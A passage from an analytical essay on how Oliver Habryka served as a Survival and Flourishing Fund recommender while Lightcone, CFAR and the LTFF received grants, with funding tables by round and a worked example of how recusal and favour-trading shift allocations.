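Habryka said he had advised about two dozen people not to start an incubator, usually because they had never produced good work of the kind they wanted to encourage. His example was a fellowship on using AI to improve reasoning, run by "FLI" according to the transcript. FLI usually means the Future of Life Institute, but the transcript may have the name wrong, since the institute's sister organisation, the Future of Life Foundation, ran a fellowship on that subject. Even if he meant the institute, he made the criticism more than five years after its $370,000 from SFF, so it is poor evidence of how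 he rated the institute in 2020. He made an exception for Chen's own incubator, Surplus, and said he was tentatively excited about it.

### Guessing at his SFF choices

In both 2020 and 2026, he favoured clear public explanation and shared infrastructure, and distrusted research that looked good mainly by conventional measures. Inferring particular SFF grants from those preferences is conjecture, though some guesses are better than others.

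AI Safety Camp is probably the best candidate for an organisation Habryka favoured as a recommender. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced $130,000 for it in the second half of 2021, months after Habryka had looked into the camp and recommended it to the Long-Term Future Fund. Andrew Critch's work at Berkeley is another candidate. Habryka wrote in 2020 that he had found Critch's thinking on alignment quite valuable, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $898,000 for that work the following year. But his praise for Critch's ideas doesn't show how much money he thought Critch could use.

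The evidence that Habryka favoured David Krueger's group is weaker than it first appears. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave the group up to $200,000 in 2021, expecting SFF to support it too, and arranged to get back the first $120,000 of anything SFF gave. The group then received $1 million through SFF's round. Habryka was both an LTFF manager and an SFF recommender at the time, but his colleague Adam Gleave signed the LTFF's explanation of its grant, and the LTFF report doesn't record how Habryka voted.

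There is even less evidence about most other grants. Habryka's signed explanations mainly concern individuals, who could not apply to SFF without a sponsoring charity. Only two of the thirteen grants, those to CHAI and AI Safety Camp, went to organisations that also appear on the SFF lists from his rounds.

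## Lightcone's money from SFF and the conflict of interest

In both rounds of 2021, Habryka helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) decide on grants while his own organisation was among the applicants. SFF's list of grants shows about $11.3 million for LessWrong and Lightcone through the S-Process from 2019 to 2026, including about $1.9 million from rounds in which SFF named him as a recommender. The table compares each grant with the total for its round, which *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives for most rounds.

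| Round | To LessWrong or Lightcone | Share of the round | Habryka a recommender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q3 | $260,000 | 30% | Unknown |
| 2019-Q4 | None | 0% | Yes |
| 2020-H1 | $430,000 | 24% | Unknown |
| 2020-H2 | None | 0% | Yes |
| 2021-H1 | $1,055,000 | 11% | Yes |
| 2021-H2 | $880,000 | 9% | Yes |
| 2022-H1 | None | 0% | Unknown |
| 2022-H2 | $1,000,000 | 10% | Not named |
| 2023-H1 | $1,733,000 | 8% | Not named |
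| 2023-H2 | $410,000 | 4% | Unknown |
| 2024 | $513,500 | 3% | Not named |
| 2025 | $1,311,000 | 4% | Not named |
| 2026 | $3,682,000 | 6% | Unknown |

"Not named" leaves open the possibility that he held an anonymous seat. The share for 2023-H2 leaves out the money that Lightspeed Grants directed.

Lightcone received the largest grant in the 2026 main round. SFF lists Tallinn and Moskovitz as the funders. If the amounts follow the order of the names, as they do in earlier entries, Moskovitz gave $3,011,000 and Tallinn gave $178,000 and pledged another $493,000 that depends on outside donations. Tallinn had been the only funder of the 2024 and 2025 rounds, so Moskovitz's arrival counts in favour of Habryka's argument that the process can attract wary donors.

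Habryka's role as a recommender made no visible difference to Lightcone's share of the money. Lightcone received 11% and 9% in the two rounds of 2021, when he was a recommender, and 10% and 8% in the next two rounds that funded it, for which SFF did not name him. Before 2021, LessWrong received nothing in the two rounds where Habryka served, but it did receive money in the two rounds whose recommenders are unknown. LessWrong may have chosen not to apply while he was a recommender, but this is a guess because SFF keeps its list of applicants private.

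### Two other organisations with ties to him

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, was for years the legal recipient of money for LessWrong and later Lightcone. It also won SFF grants for its own work. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) received SFF money while Habryka was one of its managers.

| Round | To CFAR itself | To the LTFF | Habryka a recommender? |
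|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q3 | $110,000 | None | Unknown |
| 2019-Q4 | $200,000 | None | Yes |
| 2020-H2 | $254,000 | None | Yes |
| 2021-H1 | $1,207,000 | $675,000 | Yes |
| 2021-H2 | None | $1,417,000 | Yes |
| 2022-H2 | $450,000 | None | Not named |
| 2023-H2 | None | $564,000 | Unknown |
| 2026 | $5,000 | None | Unknown |

CFAR received the largest grant in the first round of 2021, slightly more than LessWrong, and the LTFF received the largest in the second. Together, Lightcone, CFAR and the LTFF received $5.2 million of the $19.4 million that SFF distributed that year, or 27%.

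Money for Lightcone paid for the work of Habryka's own organisation, while money for the LTFF gave him more grants to help decide. According to *Long Term Future Fund May 2021 grant recommendations* (2021), he was then one of the fund's three regular managers, with Asya Bergal and Adam Gleave, and the fund had applied to SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million. That application probably brought in $675,000, so the other recommenders or the funders seem to have limited the LTFF to well under what it requested.

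### How SFF handles conflicts

Mowshowitz wrote in late 2021 that SFF's recusal rule barred recommenders from funding or debating an applicant with whom they had a conflict. He said the group voted on conflicts again if something new came up during the round. A past participant who answered questions under *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* also remembered policies on disclosure and conflicts of interest.

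SFF's announcements for Habryka's four rounds don't mention anyone's recusal, so they give no direct evidence of what he declared or how his colleagues voted. Under the rule Mowshowitz described, it is hard to see how Habryka could have kept the right to fund Lightcone in late 2021. The LTFF case is less certain, because a group might reasonably treat managing another fund as a milder conflict than running the applicant.

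LessWrong, CFAR and the LTFF all appear on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list for the first half of 2021, so nobody on the panel objected strongly enough to veto them. This is only weak, indirect evidence that everyone was comfortable with funding them, because vetoing a colleague's organisation is awkward, especially in a group of six.

### What recusal does to the money

In the invented example, recommenders A and B each direct $50,000. Suppose that A runs P, and SFF therefore bars A from funding it.

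| | P gets | Q gets | R gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funds P honestly | $54,000 | $8,000 | $38,000 |
| SFF bars A from P | $36,000 | $50,000 | $14,000 |
| A puts everything into P | $62,000 | $0 | $38,000 |

With A barred, P loses the $42,000 that A would have given it. Its next dollar then looks more valuable to B, so B gives $36,000 instead of $12,000. P ends up losing $18,000, a third of its grant.

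R loses even more, though nobody has a conflict of interest involving R. The extra $24,000 that B gives to P would otherwise have gone to R. A's entire budget goes to Q, A's second choice, which B considers worthless.

The last row shows the self-dealing that the rule is meant to prevent. If A selfishly spent everything on P, P's grant would rise to $62,000, only $8,000 above the honest result. In this case the ban moves the grant further from the honest amount than self-dealing would. But if A privately thought P was worthless, an honest A would give it nothing, and P would get $36,000 from B alone, exactly as it does under the ban. Recusal works best against people who wouldn't fund their own organisation if they judged it fairly, and it does the most harm when their high opinion of it is sincere and correct.

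The cost also depends on how much B values P. If B valued the first dollar to P at 3 instead of 8, B would spend everything on R. P would then get $50,000 if A could fund it and nothing if A were barred.

Mowshowitz thought recusal mattered less than people might expect, because others can and often do make up the difference. But he had to stay out of the decision on Lightcone, and thinks this cost it money. Both views fit the example, because a recusal takes away part of an organisation's grant if it has several supporters, but can take away all of it if it relies on one.

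In 2025, other recommenders may have made up for money that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lost through recusal. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were two of the six recommenders in the main track. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $46,000 for MIRI from that track and $1,561,000 from the freedom track, which had a separate panel of three. MIRI still received the third-largest total in the round. However, the announcement doesn't say that Bourgon and Soares recused themselves, and the main track's other four members may simply have been less keen on MIRI.

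### What recusal leaves in place

A recused recommender still has friends on the panel. Andrew Critch, who co-founded CFAR, served with Habryka in the 2019 round that gave CFAR $200,000. Even if both men stayed out of that decision, the other four recommenders had to judge a charity that mattered to two colleagues they would keep working with.

Recommenders can also trade favours without breaking the rule. Suppose B runs Q in the invented example, so SFF bars A from P and B from Q. A thinks R is worthless, so A gives $50,000 to Q. B returns the favour by giving all of B's $50,000 to P, which is almost as much as P would get if there were no rule. R gets nothing.

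Recommenders on SFF's panels have had chances for this kind of exchange. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, was a recommender alongside Habryka in the first half of 2021. AI Impacts received $303,000 in that round and LessWrong received $1,055,000. The list doesn't show whether either recommender funded the other's organisation. Each had plenty of honest reasons to do so, and in a small field an exchange of favours looks the same as two people sincerely admiring each other's work.

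Habryka's knowledge of the process was another advantage, and leaving the room could not remove it. He had helped build the software and had seen several rounds from the inside, so he knew better than almost any applicant how the process rewards a large and credible request. He could also read competing applications and hear what persuaded his colleagues. Later applications could benefit from that knowledge even in rounds where he had no seat.

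Recusal has the least effect on a recommender's relationship with the funder. A recommender who argued well in front of Tallinn could earn his respect, which could lead to another invitation or a grant. In 2024, Tallinn gave Mowshowitz an unconditional gift of $200,000 through SFF's Initiative Committee, which makes grants without applications. The same committee gave Lightcone $1,920,000 of Tallinn's money, almost four times what Lightcone received through that year's S-Process round. Recommenders have no part in the committee's grants, so recusal doesn't apply to those grants.

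Tallinn may have had excellent reasons for both decisions, since he had years of evidence about the people involved. It is also his money. But the careful voting on conflicts within a round covers only part of the money that passes between him and his advisers.

### The argument over insiders

Critics of insider funding can point to 2021, when one of the six recommenders had ties to three organisations that received 27% of the year's money. Recusal would have stopped him from directing that money himself, but the people who did direct it were colleagues he saw at long meetings. An equally good charity with nobody on the panel would have had no one there to answer questions about it. If people in the field also expect to apply to the same funders or serve on the next panel, they have reason to keep their doubts about each other's work to themselves.

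The best defence of these ties is that a panel without them would know much less. A researcher can judge whether a project is sound partly because they have worked with the people running it. LessWrong is an extreme case, since several of SFF's named recommenders have published on it, and anyone who has never used it would struggle to say what it is worth. Lightcone also continued to do well after Habryka's last known round. It was recommended $1,311,000 in 2025, including $1,245,000 from the main track and only $26,000 from the freedom track. Other people were willing to fund Lightcone without his vote, although the support came mostly from one panel.

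The LTFF made a similar defence in a draft conflict policy, *Request for Feedback*. It expected to make a significant share of its grants to people and organisations its managers already knew, so it proposed that few conflicts should block a grant or make a manager withdraw completely. In return, it proposed that managers should be very open about their conflicts. For example, it said they should definitely disclose a romantic or sexual relationship.

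Some of the debate over the draft concerned what happens when too many managers withdraw from a decision. A grant could then depend on one person's judgment, or the fund could miss its best opportunities. One critic agreed that this would be bad but thought the fund was responsible for designing a strict policy that avoided it. The critic argued that at least two people should make every decision and that nobody should lose a grant because they knew several managers.

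At the time, the LTFF handled conflicts of interest informally. Managers listed their conflicts in a shared spreadsheet, and the others decided whether the conflicted manager should withdraw from the vote. Until then, they had always accepted that manager's own assessment. The managers may have been honest and careful, but it was still unclear whether the group would overrule a colleague.

The defence is stronger for the LTFF than for SFF. A fund with three regular managers can easily run out of people to judge a grant. SFF had six recommenders with separate budgets, so one recommender who liked an organisation and had no conflict could still fund it. A stricter rule would therefore do less harm at SFF, although the example with B's low valuation shows that some good applicants would lose funding.

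The draft policy represented the LTFF as a group, not Habryka personally. But it fits his preference for part-time recommenders, who will often have conflicts, and for open disagreement rather than blocking rules. On this view, the protection against conflicts of interest is that a funder can see who recommended what and decide how far to trust them.

That works for a funder who can read the notes, but the public can't check any of it. SFF could easily fix part of this. It already marks disowned grants with asterisks that show how many recommenders objected, without naming those recommenders. A similar mark would have shown how many recused themselves from the 2021 decision on Lightcone and protected anonymous members just as well.

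### When the organiser also needs money

The problem was more acute with Lightspeed Grants in 2023, because Lightcone ran the whole round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's combined table lists no money for Lightcone from Lightspeed and $410,000 from SFF, which used different recommenders. SFF's round used Lightspeed's decisions as inputs, and Lightcone's money came from a panel it had not assembled. Lightcone may have had a rule against funding itself or may simply not have applied to Lightspeed, but either way the separation was cleaner than recusal.

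The separation did not cover everyone connected to Lightcone. Lightspeed recommended about $198,000 for the LTFF. It also gave about $102,000 in support to three projects by the writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a year after SFF had listed a small grant to her "c/o Lightcone". These may have been good grants, and excluding everyone who had worked with Lightcone would have ruled out a lot of the field. The LTFF faced the same difficulty.

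The fee on Lightcone Commons gives Lightcone its own income, but four $20 million rounds a year would bring in at most $2.4 million. Lightcone received or was promised $3.7 million through SFF in 2026, so it will probably keep asking for grants.

Lightcone will also be asking some of its customers for money. Tallinn and Moskovitz, who funded Lightcone's SFF grant that year, are also among the first funders of the Commons, as *AI safety funder bulletin* notes. A recommender who thought Lightcone had too much money would have to tell its donors so on Lightcone's own platform, and might wonder whether Habryka would invite them back.

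Recommenders on the Commons may propose any organisation, including Lightcone unless a rule excludes it. Such a rule would cost Lightcone little, because Tallinn and Moskovitz can give to it directly or through SFF, where Habryka doesn't choose the judges.
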